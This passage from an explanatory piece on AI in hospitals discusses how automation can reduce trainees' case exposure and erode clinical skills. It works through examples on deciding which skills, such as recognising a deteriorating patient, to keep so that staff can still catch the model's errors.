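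A model that takes over entire cases would leave juniors with less to learn from. Suppose a hospital trainee needs 500 supervised cases and used to get 1,000 a year, but the model now handles 800 of them. Training would take two and a half years instead of six months. The hospital could create training posts with 300 of the automated cases reserved for each trainee per year, which would shorten training to a year. If supervision takes ten minutes per case, those 300 cases would take 50 hours of a senior colleague's time. A manager who counts only this year's savings may refuse, but the hospital will eventually need someone to replace the senior colleague.

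Professional bodies have begun to set expectations. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* covers preparation before adopting AI, core training and requirements for maintaining competence. Experts developed it through a formal consensus process, so it is better evidence of what they consider sensible than of what works.

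### Which skills are worth keeping

Some skills may no longer be worth maintaining. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre summarised one response to the Polish study as "who cares if more cancer is identified", and the opposing view as a worry that a biased AI could make mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it. The first response is reasonable if people do better with AI than they did before it. In the Polish study, however, detection with AI was no higher than unaided detection had been before AI was introduced.

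Whether to keep a skill depends on how often someone will need it, how much harm it prevents each time, and how much time and money it takes to maintain. The hospital should count a skill as needed when the model is wrong as well as when it is off.

Suppose the risk score is unavailable for five days a year. On each of those days, nurses in practice notice 18 of the 24 patients the score would have correctly flagged, while nurses out of practice notice 12. Keeping nurses in practice would then help 30 patients a year. But the score also misses at least 21 deteriorating patients on every day it runs. If nurses in practice notice 14 of these and nurses out of practice notice 10, the difference over the other 360 days is 1,440 patients. Most of the skill's value therefore comes from ordinary days, and counting only the outages could make it seem not worth maintaining.

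By this test, the hospital could let nurses forget how to add up an older risk score by hand, because a spare computer or a printed table could do it. It should maintain their ability to recognise a patient who is getting worse, because its whole system of oversight relies on that skill. It could reconsider if a trial showed that another safeguard, such as a second model that fails on different patients, caught the same errors as the nurses. Until then, if the hospital lets the skill lapse, it should no longer count the nurses' review as a safeguard.
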